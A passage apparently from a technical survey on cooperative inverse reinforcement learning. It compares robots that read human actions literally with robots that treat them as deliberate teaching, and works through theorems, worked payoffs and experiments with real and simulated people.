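The pedagogic robot's certainty also depends on the teacher being perfectly rational. If she is noisy, with a parameter $\beta^H$, the same table gives a probability for A of about 31% at $\beta^H = 1$, 71% at 5 and 95% at 10. The lowest of these is slightly below the literal robot's ceiling. The less noise she expects from the literal robot, the more precise she has to be, because the differences between her moves shrink exponentially. With $\beta^R = 10$, she needs a $\beta^H$ of about 545 to bring the pedagogic robot's belief in A up to one half. A designer can set $\beta^R$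 to 1 in the algorithm, but can't make a person imagine a robot with exactly that much noise.

The block game is also easier than it looks, because both goals need at least one more side block and the pedagogic robot adds one whichever signal it sees. A robot that ignored the human and always placed its block at the side would do equally well with someone who knew this and supplied the other block. The example shows how teaching changes the robot's belief, but it is weak evidence that the robot must infer the goal to help the human.

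The general theorem has two conditions. First, the teacher's best actions for each goal must not be best for any other goal, so that every goal has a distinct signal. Second, signalling must be free. If $V^O(s;\theta)$ is the most that the team could earn if the robot knew θ from the start, and $Q^O$ is the value of a pair of actions under the same assumption, then every signal $a^H$ for θ must satisfy

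$$\max_{a^R} Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = V^O(s; \theta).$$

The distinct signal makes the pedagogic robot certain of θ after one action, so the pair can then play as though both had always known θ. Since sending the signal doesn't reduce their reward, they earn $V^O(s;\theta)$, the same as a team with full information. No pair of policies can earn more, so theirs is optimal and neither player can gain by deviating.

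To check the conditions, the algorithm computes what the literal robot would believe after each human action and how it would respond. It then lists the teacher's best actions for each goal. If an action appears on two lists, or if a signal would reduce the reward, the algorithm reports that the method doesn't apply. Otherwise it returns the lists, and the robot can look up the goal from the action it sees. Once the values under full information are known, the running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.

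Many games fail the test. In the office-supplies game there are infinitely many values of θ and only three human actions, so most values have to share a signal. Signaling can also require the person to give up some reward, such as the 0.02 she loses at θ = 0.49. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the case of shared signals, where an action only narrows down the goal. The Minecraft houses described earlier fall under this case, since the assistant couldn't work out from any single block which of more than $10^{400}$ plans the person has in mind.

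## Which mismatch between assumed and actual human costs more?

A literal robot infers too little from a pedagogic human, and a pedagogic robot infers too much from a literal one. Milli and Dragan prove that the first pairing does at least as well as the second in any game with a shared payoff. They argue that a literal robot may therefore be the safer choice. The proof is correct, but which robot to build depends on how much each mismatch lowers the payoff and how many people are pedagogic.

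### A proof in three steps

Let $U(H,R)$ be the joint payoff of a human policy $H$ and a robot policy $R$, averaged over the possible values of θ and over chance. As before, $H_0$ and $R_0$ are the literal human and robot, and $H_1$ and $R_1$ are the pedagogic ones. From best to worst, the teams are the pedagogic human with the pedagogic robot, the pedagogic human with the literal robot, the literal human with the literal robot, and the literal human with the pedagogic robot, though neighbours may tie. Only one player changes from each team to the next, which keeps the proof short.

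1. $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$. The human is pedagogic in both teams. $R_1$ is the best response to her, so no other robot can earn more with her.
2. $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$. The robot is literal in both teams. The pedagogic human's policy is an improving response to this robot, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$. The human is literal in both teams, and $R_0$ is the best response to her.

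The payoff can be reward, as in CIRL, or how often the robot guesses θ correctly. Milli and Dragan note that the argument also works at higher levels of the recursion, as long as the two levels are adjacent. It doesn't work for levels that are two apart, because a level-2 teacher has improved her policy with the pedagogic robot as her partner, and a literal robot isn't guaranteed to understand her any better than it understands a literal human.

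The comparison between the two mismatched teams doesn't need the inequality in which $R_1$ is a best response. The other two inequalities together show that $U(H_1,R_0)$ is at least as large as $U(H_0,R)$ for any robot $R$, including the pedagogic robot and one that ignores the human. By definition, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, and the pedagogic human does no worse with that robot than the literal human does. The theorem is therefore not evidence of a special weakness in pedagogic inference.

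### Four payoffs in the block game

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, goal A needs two more blocks at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. The game is small enough to compute all four payoffs by hand. Suppose again that the prior probability of A is 0.2 and that both players are rational.

At this prior, the literal robot builds B whatever the human does, while the pedagogic robot adds a side block after either move. A literal human who wants B plays the side move half the time, in which case the pedagogic robot builds A.

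| Team | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, pedagogic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages are in the order the theorem requires, with a tie in the middle because teaching can't change what this literal robot builds.

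Raising the prior for A to one half makes the two robots act identically. After a side move, the literal robot now gives A a probability of 2/3 and adds a side block, as the pedagogic robot does. After a top move, both robots also add a side block. The literal robot with the pedagogic human still earns 2, while the pedagogic robot with the literal human earns 1.5. Since the robots act identically, the difference between these mismatched teams comes entirely from the human.

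A designer can choose the robot but not the human, so the useful comparison is between two robots paired with the same human. Neither robot ranks higher overall. The pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal robot with people who teach, but no better with people who don't.

### How many people have to teach?

Suppose that a share $q$ of people are pedagogic and the rest are literal. Let $G$ be what the pedagogic robot gains over the literal robot with a pedagogic human, and $L$ what it loses with a literal human:

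$$G = U(H_1,R_1) - U(H_1,R_0), \qquad L = U(H_0,R_0) - U(H_0,R_1).$$

The theorem guarantees that neither number is negative. On average, the pedagogic robot is better if $qG > (1-q)L$, which means

$$q > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If both numbers are zero, the choice of robot doesn't matter. The theorem is about the gap between the two mismatched teams, which equals $L$ plus whatever teaching adds when the robot is literal. This gap doesn't include $G$, so it can be large even in a game where the pedagogic robot is clearly the better choice.

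In the block game with a prior of 0.2, $G$ is $2 - 1.6 = 0.4$ and $L$ is $1.6 - 1.2 = 0.4$. The pedagogic robot is better if more than half of people teach. This threshold isn't in the 2026 paper, but it follows from the paper's payoffs, and the same arithmetic works for any prior $b$ below 1/3. With pedagogic humans, the literal robot fails everyone who wants A, which costs 2 each time, so $G = 2b$. With literal humans, the pedagogic robot loses 2 whenever someone who wants B happens to play the side move, or $1-b$ on average, but it gains $2b$ by serving those who want A. This gives $L = 1-3b$ and a threshold of

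$$\frac{L}{G+L} = \frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

| Prior probability of A | Share of people who must teach for the pedagogic robot to be better |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 1/3 or more | the robots act alike |

If almost nobody wants A, the ability to ask for it is worth little, and nearly every side move from a literal human is a random choice by someone who wants B. The pedagogic robot then needs almost everyone in the population to be a teacher. When the prior on A is 0.3, it needs only one person in seven to be a teacher.

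The penalty for a mistake also changes the threshold. In the earlier parcel example, crossing the grass earns 1 if it is fine and loses $c$ if it is off limits, with even odds. When $c$ is below 1/2, the literal robot crosses even after seeing the person take the pavement, while the pedagogic robot stays off.

With a pedagogic human, the literal robot therefore crosses grass that is off limits half the time, so $G = c/2$. With a literal human, the pedagogic robot misses a good crossing a quarter of the time but avoids a bad one half the time, so $L = 1/4 - c/2$. The threshold is therefore $1-2c$. If the penalty $c$ for a wrong crossing is only 0.01, the pedagogic robot does better only when more than 98% of people teach. If the penalty is 0.4, the threshold falls to 20%. The literal robot in this example acts on ambiguous evidence, which helps when the penalty is small and hurts when it is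 large. The example therefore doesn't support a general rule that the literal robot is the more cautious one.

Neither kind of loss has an upper limit that holds for every game. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that helps a person choose among slot machines when neither knows which one pays best. This setting extends CIRL, in which the human knows θ from the start. The pair can learn as well as possible if she uses her choices only to encode what she has seen. But the same strategies can do arbitrarily badly if the robot reads her choices with a different code. For example, she might choose the left machine to report a win and the right machine to report a loss. A robot with the code reversed would count every win as a loss, and further rounds would only add to its false evidence.

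Milli and Dragan simulated mixed populations in a grid with eight possible reward functions. They estimated from real people's demonstrations that the pedagogic model better described 70% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a population in which 70% followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot guessed the reward function correctly 90% of the time. The mixture lowered its accuracy by about ten percentage points and hardly affected the literal robot's, but the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the threshold in that simulation must be below 70%.

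The threshold formula treats each person as either a teacher or not. Real people may switch between the two, and the simulations suggest that this is easier for a pedagogic robot to handle. When every simulated person chose half of her actions by each model, the robot's accuracy was 97%. It fell to 90% when the proportion varied from person to person, as it did in the estimates for individuals. Switching is likely easier to handle because a demonstration contains many steps, so someone who teaches half the time will probably give at least one clear signal, while someone who never teaches may give none.

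### When the steps of the proof fail

The literal robot is guaranteed to be best for literal humans only if it has a correct model of how they choose, has the right prior and plans perfectly. In the block game, suppose the robot's prior for A is 0.2 but 40% of people want A. With literal humans, the literal robot builds B every time and earns $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. The pedagogic robot earns $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$. It does better even though its model of these people is wrong, because its response to a side move doesn't depend on the prior. With this prior, the literal robot does worse than the pedagogic robot whenever more than a third of people want A.

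The assumption about the human is weaker, since it only requires that teaching leave her no worse off with the literal robot than literal behaviour would. Some teachers don't meet even this requirement. In the earlier example of the wet grass, a person with κ = 0.3 will cross at any cost up to 0.2 to show the robot that the grass is fine. If none of the robot's errands depend on whether the grass is fine, she gains nothing by crossing and earns less than a literal human would. A teacher who cares about the robot's beliefs only insofar as they improve its actions would not make this mistake, but she could still misjudge how the robot will react.

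The pedagogic robot is best with people who teach only if they teach exactly as its model predicts. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the model has to describe both what people want to convey and what they imagine the robot will conclude. If the model is wrong, $G$ can be negative, and then a literal robot is better even when everyone teaches. In Milli and Dragan's tests on demonstrations by real people, the literal robot did better, although the difference was not significant.

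### Sixteen pairings in a kitchen

Malik and colleagues tested these combinations in the four-recipe kitchen. Their simulated human was either pedagogic or literal, and either rational or noisy. They planned one robot for each of these four humans and had every robot cook with every human. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the right meal.

| Actual human | Robot expects rational pedagogic | Robot expects noisy pedagogic | Robot expects rational literal | Robot expects noisy literal | Average |
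|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational pedagogic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.754 | 0.939 |
| Noisy pedagogic | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 | 0.914 |
| Rational literal | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.699 |
| Noisy literal | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 | 0.407 |
| Average | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.664 | |

To compare these numbers with the theorem, hold the amount of noise fixed and vary only whether each player is literal or pedagogic.

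| Team | Both versions noisy | Both versions rational |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot | 0.969 | 1 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0.752 | 1 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0.484 | 0.698 |
| Literal human, pedagogic robot | 0.409 | 0.743 |

The noisy teams follow the ranking, but the last two rational teams are reversed. The pedagogic robot did better with a literal human than the robot that Malik and colleagues had planned for such a human.

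Chance may explain the 0.045 difference between the two results. The reported spreads, 0.46 and 0.45, are how much individual attempts vary when each one either succeeds or fails and about 70% succeed. They don't show how precise the averages are. Each team would need roughly 800 attempts before a difference of this size exceeded two standard errors.

The theorem also may not apply exactly to this experiment. It concerns the payoff that the robot maximises, which here is discounted reward and so favours meals that are ready sooner, while the table counts correct meals however late they are. A rational literal human may also have several equally good ingredients to choose from, and a robot that expects her to break such ties differently is no longer her best response. Either effect could let another robot score slightly higher.

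The teacher in the kitchen also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem's teacher improves on literal behaviour with a literal robot as her partner, whereas the kitchen teacher's policy comes from the joint solution, in which her partner expects to be taught. The proof therefore doesn't ensure that a literal robot will interpret her correctly. In practice, the literal robot did much better with her than with a literal human, by 0.268 when both humans were noisy and by 0.302 when both were rational.

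In the noisy results, the large gap between the mismatched teams (0.752 against 0.409) has little bearing on which robot to choose. Compared with the literal robot, the pedagogic robot gains 0.217 with a teacher and loses only 0.075 with a literal human, so it is the better choice if more than about 26% of people teach. In the rational results, it does at least as well with either human, so there is no threshold to calculate. These figures are rough because the averages are uncertain, but they don't favour the literal robot.

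### Why the human matters more than the robot

In the kitchen, the human's behaviour changes the outcome far more than the robot's model of her does. Averaged over everything else, replacing a literal human with a pedagogic one raises the success rate by 0.37, while replacing a literal robot with a pedagogic one raises it by 0.05. The human's behaviour matters more because only she knows the recipe. If her action is equally likely under two recipes, the robot can't tell them apart from that action, however it interprets it. But if she picks an action that fits only one recipe, even a robot that doesn't expect teaching can often work out what she wants.

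Noise also does less damage to pedagogic humans, lowering their average success by only 0.025, compared with 0.29 for literal humans. In the Boltzmann model, a person makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A pedagogic human counts the robot's response as part of the value of her action, so she rarely sends a signal that would lead it to the wrong meal. A literal human doesn't, so she has no particular reason to avoid confusing the robot. A very noisy pedagogic human still mostly fails, as in the earlier kitchen where β was 1.

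Three of the four robots average between 0.762 and 0.766. The fourth, which expects a noisy literal human, averages 0.664. It succeeds only about 75% of the time with either kind of teacher, while the robot that expects a rational literal human succeeds at least 97% of the time. A plausible explanation is that a robot that expects noise treats even a deliberate signal as a possible accident. If so, assuming a literal human is not always safe, because the amount of noise the robot expects can matter as much as whether it expects teaching. But the robot that expects a noisy literal human is also the best partner for one, so a designer who expects mostly such people would still choose it.

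Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten versions of each human instead of two. Five versions differed in how they chose actions: rational, Boltzmann with β = 1 or β = 5, and epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.01. The other five chose actions in the same ways but received an extra reward of 0.25 every time they did nothing. This is a demanding test for a teaching strategy because doing nothing can itself be a signal, as in the earlier solution where waiting meant "sandwich", and a human who likes waiting can send that signal by accident. As before, teams were much more successful when the human taught, and their success then depended less on her other flaws.

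Milli and Dragan suggest putting effort into making robots that people find easy to teach, which fits these results. They speculate that simpler robots may have an advantage here. Their ranking gives this some support, since a literal robot does at least as well when its user improves on literal behaviour. But the ranking doesn't show that a literal robot is easier to teach than a pedagogic one, because that depends on what people expect each robot to understand.

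Laidlaw and colleagues tested other kinds of mismatch in a larger experiment. They built eight models of people playing their Minecraft game, some by maximising reward, some by imitating recorded players and some by combining the two. They trained an assistant on each model and tested it with every other model for 100 games. In most pairings, the simulated person finished at least as much of the house as when playing alone, and took fewer actions. So an assistant trained on an imperfect human model usually still helped somewhat. Assistants trained on the combined models seemed to do best overall. But none of the eight models was designed as a teacher, so the experiment doesn't test whether wrongly expecting teaching is worse than missing it.

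### More control and a lower payoff

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan with a different argument for the pedagogic robot. They write that such a robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control over the outcome. They add that it is less overconfident than literal robots.

Their own block game supports the claim about control, at least when the prior for A is 0.2 and the robot expects a rational teacher. The human can get either shape from the pedagogic robot but only B from the literal one. Oddly, only the literal robot changes its action in response to hers, and the change cancels her choice.

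This kind of control helps a human only if she uses it. A literal human who wants B doesn't know that her move will decide the result, so she picks at random and gets the wrong structure half the time. Literal humans therefore average a reward of 1.2 with the pedagogic robot and 1.6 with the literal one. Giving people more control can lower their reward, so the argument from control doesn't refute the theorem.

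The pedagogic robot is overconfident here. When a literal human plays the side move, the chance that she wants A is only 1/3, but the pedagogic robot is certain that she does. The literal robot estimates this chance correctly, but its estimate leads it to build B for everyone.

The claim that accuracy doesn't matter is also too strong, because the human's control depends on what the robot assumes. If the robot expects a noisy teacher with $\beta^H = 1$, it gives A a probability of about 31% after a side move, as calculated earlier, and adds a top block. It builds B every time, just like the literal robot. The robot has to expect a fairly reliable teacher to give the human control from this starting point, and that assumption makes it overconfident with literal humans.

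The argument from control is stronger if the designer cares about more than the average. People who want A always earn 0 with the literal robot, whether they teach or not. With the pedagogic robot, the lowest average for either goal is 1, which literal humans who want B earn. A designer who wanted to protect the people with the rarest goal would choose the pedagogic robot even if nobody taught.

A literal human who wants B may also learn to always play the top move, which gets her B every time without losing anything. Until she learns this, the pedagogic robot earns 0.4 less per structure than the literal one, and afterwards it earns 0.4 more. If she takes ten structures to learn it, the pedagogic robot catches up after twenty in total. A human who wants A from the literal robot can't solve her problem this way, because neither of her moves gets her A.

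## Which model works best with real people?

The theorem and the simulations don't show how many people teach or whether they teach the way the pedagogic model predicts. In the experiments below, people teach when they have a reason to, and both algorithms and human learners then learn more from them. Whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it is much less clear. A reanalysis of one experiment slightly favours the literal robot, and a small pilot study favours the pedagogic one.

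### Sixty people on a coloured grid

Most of the evidence comes from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, for which Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online. Participants moved a marker across a grid to a yellow goal tile worth 10 points. White tiles were worth 0 points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). The three colours therefore give eight possible reward functions, and θ determines which one applies.

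Everyone first practised with all eight. The researchers then split the participants into two groups and told both groups which colours were safe in each round. One group played for points, at two cents each. The other group also earned points, but the researchers told them that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. They said this learner's points would be added to the participant's own bonus. The different grid matters because a learner on the same grid could copy the path without learning anything about the colours. Two participants had missing data, which left 29 in each group.

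People who played for themselves mostly took an efficient route to the goal. People who were teaching detoured across safe colours, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and stepped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average | Playing for themselves | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of tiles visited that were coloured, after the first coloured one | 82% | 87% |
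| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences are significant (p < 0.01). Teaching took these people extra time but had no other drawback, since steps carried no penalty and the two groups earned about the same number of points. How often people went back over tiles also varied much more among the teachers than in the other group.

Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. The algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the teaching group's demonstrations, so a robot can benefit from teaching even when its algorithm doesn't account for it.

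### Two robots, one set of demonstrations

Milli and Dragan ran a literal robot and a pedagogic robot on the same recordings. Both robots started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, updated them after every step, and guessed the function with the highest posterior. A guess counted as correct only if it was right about all three colours. From most to least accurate, the pairings were:

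1. literal robot, people who were teaching
2. pedagogic robot, people who were teaching
3. literal robot, people playing for themselves
4. pedagogic robot, people playing for themselves

The theorem implies the opposite order for the first two. Milli and Dragan conclude that the robot should be literal whether or not the person is teaching, but the data are too weak to support that. With people who were teaching, the difference between the two robots was not significant, and with groups this small, a modest advantage for either could easily go undetected. The significant difference they report is between the two mismatched teams, which differ in the human as well as the robot.

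With real teachers, the pedagogic robot lost the advantage it had in simulation. When Milli and Dragan generated demonstrations from the pedagogic model itself, the pedagogic robot was the more accurate of the two. The real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in some way that made the robot less accurate.

The scoring also slightly favours the literal robot. That robot typically errs by inferring too little, and the scoring uses only the guess with the highest posterior, ignoring how strong the inference was. In the earlier choice between grass and pavement, both robots would guess "off limits" after seeing someone on the pavement, although the literal robot would be less sure. They would therefore score as equally accurate with any human.

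### Why did the pedagogic robot fall short?

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach had not done so, so they checked which model gave a higher probability to each person's moves. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the people playing for themselves, while the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. That is 21 people out of 30, although Ho and colleagues report 29 in the group. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere between about 52% and 83%.

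In the simulation described earlier, this 70% share lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains part of the shortfall. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot in that simulation, while with real people it was slightly less accurate. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest of the shortfall to unknown ways in which people depart from the model.

They also tried a model in which each person uses the pedagogic model to pick some of her actions and the literal model to pick the rest. For the teaching group as a whole, an even split fitted best. For individuals, the best fits tended to be mostly pedagogic or mostly literal, so people seem to differ a lot. Giving the pedagogic robot this better-fitting model didn't make it more accurate, because a model that predicts actions better doesn't always help a robot infer θ.

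The mixture's good fit is only limited evidence that people switch between teaching and acting literally. Even a mixture with 1% of one model fitted far better than either model alone. Suppose a person makes a move with a probability of one in a million under the pedagogic model and one in four under the literal model. Adding 1% of the literal model makes that move about 2,500 times as likely and lowers the probability of any other move by at most 1%. A few very surprising moves could therefore account for much of the improvement. Mixing in completely random moves might have helped as much, but Milli and Dragan don't report that comparison.

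People whom the literal model fits better may also be teaching in their own way. In another experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, 59 people had to reach one of three goals on a grid, and some of them also had to show a partner which goal it was. For two of the goals, the pedagogic model predicts that people showing the goal will take a route that rules out the alternatives early. They did so in 1.82 of three rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. For the third goal, in the corner, the model predicts no difference between the groups, but those showing it zigzagged in 0.83 rounds on average, compared with 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that the zigzag signals that the person is heading straight for the corner, but a robot with the pedagogic model wouldn't recognise it as a signal.

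Some of the shortfall may come from the model's parameter values rather than its form. Milli and Dragan describe it as a state-of-the-art model tuned to human data, and they took its parameters from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. Ho and colleagues chose those values so that simulated paths would look similar to human ones, which is a much looser standard than fitting the values to each person's moves.

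Two of those values could matter a great deal. The teacher's discount factor is 0.9, so she loses about a point by delaying the 10-point goal by one step. Real participants lost nothing by wandering, and some took more than 25 steps. The model also assumes that the teacher imagines the observer comparing her with a very noisy literal human, with β = 1/3. At that β, a move that loses 2 points is still about half as likely as one that loses none, so the teacher has a reason to repeat herself. For people who act only for themselves, the same paper uses β = 12.5, at which hardly anyone would step on a dangerous tile by accident, so one step would be enough.

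How often a teacher should repeat a step therefore depends on what kind of observer she has in mind, and people probably differ in this. If a real teacher repeats a step more or less often than the model predicts, the pedagogic robot may infer a different reward function to account for it. The literal robot just treats each step on a tile as a little more evidence that the tile is safe. Nobody has shown that this is what went wrong, but it would explain why the unknown deviations affect the literal robot less.

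Later fits to the same recordings support the general form of the pedagogic model. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues fitted the parameters to each person separately and tested whether adding a wish to teach improved the fit. It did so significantly for the teaching group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for people playing for themselves (p = 0.15). On their measure of improvement, a score above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level for one person. The teachers averaged 13.5, but with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the model explains some of them very well and others hardly better than the literal model does. So the pedagogic robot's problem was probably using one set of parameters for everyone, though a model fitted to each person might still infer the wrong reward.

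### Do human learners gain from expecting to be taught?

People also have to decide whether a demonstration is meant to teach them. To test how much this matters, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 recordings from the coloured grid to new participants. Each participant watched one recording and judged which colours were safe. Half read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours. The rest weren't told this. Both halves saw recordings from both groups, so the experiment separates the effect of real teaching from the effect of expecting it.

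| | Odds of a correct answer | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator was teaching | 1.5 times higher | 3.3 points higher |
| The observer expected teaching | 1.14 times higher | 3.6 points higher |

If observers would otherwise be right 80% of the time, for example, real teaching would raise their accuracy to about 86%, while expecting teaching would raise it to about 82%. Expecting teaching increased their confidence as much as real teaching did, but improved their accuracy far less. This fits the earlier concern that an observer who expects teaching will draw conclusions that are too strong.

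According to the theory, expecting teaching should help with teachers and hurt with everyone else. In the experiment, the benefit didn't differ significantly between recordings made by teachers and those made by non-teachers (p = 0.52). But the standard error for that difference was 0.14 on the log-odds scale, slightly larger than the overall benefit of 0.13, so the study could easily have missed a harmful effect with the non-teachers.

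In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues also gave the same human demonstrations to a literal and a pedagogic model observer. They write that the results followed the same general pattern as people's judgments, in which expecting teaching helped a little. Milli and Dragan had found that it hurt slightly on the same recordings. They counted a guess as correct only if all three colours were right, while Ho and colleagues measured the probability that the observer gave to the truth about each colour. If the choice of measure can change which interpretation does better, the difference between the two interpretations is probably small on this task.

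The 2021 paper adds an experiment in which teaching meant losing points. Eighty new participants crossed a grid, losing a point for every step and 10 points for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile. In some rounds the jumpers were strong and worked three times out of four, and in others they were weak and worked once in four. The researchers told all the participants which kind of jumper they had, and 41 of them also had to show this to a partner, whose answer would win or lose them 50 points.

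The teachers jumped more often, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red. A risky jump is informative even when it fails, because someone who knew that the jumpers were weak wouldn't try it. The observer can make this inference only by considering what the demonstrator knows, as both literal and pedagogic observers do. A teacher who expected the observer only to count successful jumps would have no reason to take the risk. The teachers were therefore willing to risk landing on red to give a clear signal, as the pedagogic model predicts, although they were teaching how the world works rather than what they wanted.

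Another 320 people watched the recordings. Demonstrations by teachers more than doubled the odds that an observer would correctly identify the jumpers. Telling observers to expect teaching made no difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest this was because observers had only two possibilities to choose between, which left little to infer.

Expecting to be taught can matter much more when an action has no practical purpose. Ho and colleagues apply their model to an experiment by Butler and Markman, in which an adult who was tidying up put a magnetic block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. They tried harder to pick up clips with them if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had placed the block silently or seemed to drop it by accident. A literal observer would see putting the block on the clips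 as a mistake in tidying, but an observer who expects teaching can see it as a demonstration and conclude that blocks of this kind are supposed to be magnetic. On the coloured grid, by contrast, walking over a tile is evidence that it is safe even if nobody means it as a lesson.

In all these experiments, the learner saw what the teacher saw, but a robot with different sensors may not. *Show or Tell?* used a cooperative teaching game to compare demonstrations with verbal explanations when teacher and learner perceive a scene differently. The mismatch harmed explanations more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

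### Twelve people in a simulated kitchen

Malik and colleagues tested the pedagogic and literal robots in live cooperation. Twelve people cooked with virtual versions of both, in a balanced order. In each round, only the participant knew which of two to five recipes to make. There were three ingredients, and each player had two turns, with the robot moving first. The researchers called the pedagogic robot a "student" that expected to be taught, and the literal one an "observer" that would learn by watching people do the task as well as they could. They told participants which one they were working with.

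Over all rounds, the team made the right meal more often with the pedagogic robot, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The size of the advantage depended significantly on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, and the pedagogic robot did significantly better with five. However, each person cooked only one five-recipe meal with each robot, so the five-recipe result comes from 24 meals.

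Participants also rated the pedagogic robot higher on every scale, including fluency, trust and capability. Nine of the twelve found it easier to work with and ten preferred it. One man found the literal robot easier but preferred the pedagogic one because he felt it "understood" him better. These ratings are hard to interpret because people may expect more from a partner described as a student who wants to learn from them. Ten of the twelve also had a technical background, which may have helped them work out how to signal.

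Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One woman had always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If most of them did this, the pilot mainly compares how the two robots do when people teach them. If they instead followed the labels, it compares a teacher paired with a pedagogic robot to a literal human paired with a literal robot. According to the theorem, the pedagogic robot should do better in both cases, as long as people behave as they do in the models. So the pilot is some evidence that the model of teaching was good enough for this cooking task. But the researchers never paired the pedagogic robot with people who had been told it would only watch, so we can learn little from the results about what happens when it wrongly expects to be taught.

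Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" in the main text but describe its evidence as strong in the appendix. The more cautious description is right, because the study had twelve participants and the labels gave away the difference between the robots.

### Why the two studies disagree

The reanalysis and the pilot gave the robots different problems and different kinds of teachers.

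| | Milli and Dragan | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people thought they were teaching | another person | a robot labelled "student" or "observer" |
| What the robot saw before it had to decide | a whole path across the grid | one human action before its last move |
| What counted as success | the right guess about all three colours | the right meal |

A pedagogic robot has a bigger advantage over a literal one in the kitchen than on the grid. In the kitchen, the robot sees only one human action before its last move, and a literal robot often can't tell from one useful ingredient which dish the human wants. On the grid, a teacher can walk over every safe colour before the robot has to guess, so a literal robot gets plenty of evidence too. A long path also gives the pedagogic robot more chances to misinterpret a step that doesn't fit its model of the human.

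This would explain why the advantage in the kitchen appeared only with five recipes. With few recipes, one ingredient is often enough for either robot to identify the right one. With five recipes and only four possible actions (three ingredients or waiting), the same action must signal at least two recipes. The robot then has to work out which recipes are still possible and choose an action that suits them, and it can do this better if it knows that she chose her action to rule out as many recipes as she could.

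The instructions probably mattered as well. In the grid experiment, people were teaching an imagined human learner, got no feedback, and couldn't know how the learner would interpret them. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot then interpreted their moves as lessons for a literal observer. Someone who expects a clever human learner might give a shorter or subtler demonstration than the model predicts. In the kitchen experiment, the researchers told people what each robot expected, and participants could watch how it responded. This makes it easier for the human and the robot to agree on what each action means, but an ordinary user may not get that explanation.

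The studies also define success differently. The grid robot had to get every colour right, even if a mistake would never have affected what it did next. The kitchen robot could make the right meal with a wrong or uncertain belief about the recipe, as long as its next ingredient was useful. A robot with an imperfect model of teaching can therefore fail the grid test and still work well with a person in the kitchen.

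A larger experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same people both robots and varying what researchers tell them about each robot independently of how it works. The results would then include mismatches, where people teach a robot that isn't designed for it or don't teach one that is. Until someone runs this experiment, designers have more reason to help people teach than to assume that they will.

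## Can the human model be learned from data?

A designer can record what people do and fit a human model to the recordings, instead of guessing how people choose. This can work well if the designer already knows what the recorded people wanted. If not, the designer has to infer both what a person wants and how she turns her wishes into actions, and behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both.

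### One habit, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. A robot's human model is meant to represent this planner.

Suppose a woman takes tea every time she can choose between tea and coffee. At least three explanations fit.

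| Her planner | What she wants |
|---|---|
| always takes the better drink | tea |
| always takes the worse drink | coffee |
| takes tea out of habit, whatever she wants | could be either |

Leave habit aside, and say the robot gives a probability $r$ to her taking the better drink and $1-r$ to her taking the worse one. It starts with even odds on which drink she prefers. After it sees her take tea,

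$$P(\text{prefers tea} \mid \text{takes tea}) = \frac{r \cdot \tfrac12}{r \cdot \tfrac12 + (1-r)\cdot \tfrac12} = r.$$

Seeing her choose tea a hundred more times leaves the robot's probability that she prefers tea at $r$, because both remaining explanations predict every choice with certainty. If the robot has no opinion about her rationality, it sets $r$ to 1/2 and learns nothing about her taste. If it sets $r$ to 0.99, it becomes 99% sure that she prefers tea, but that confidence comes entirely from its assumption about her rationality.

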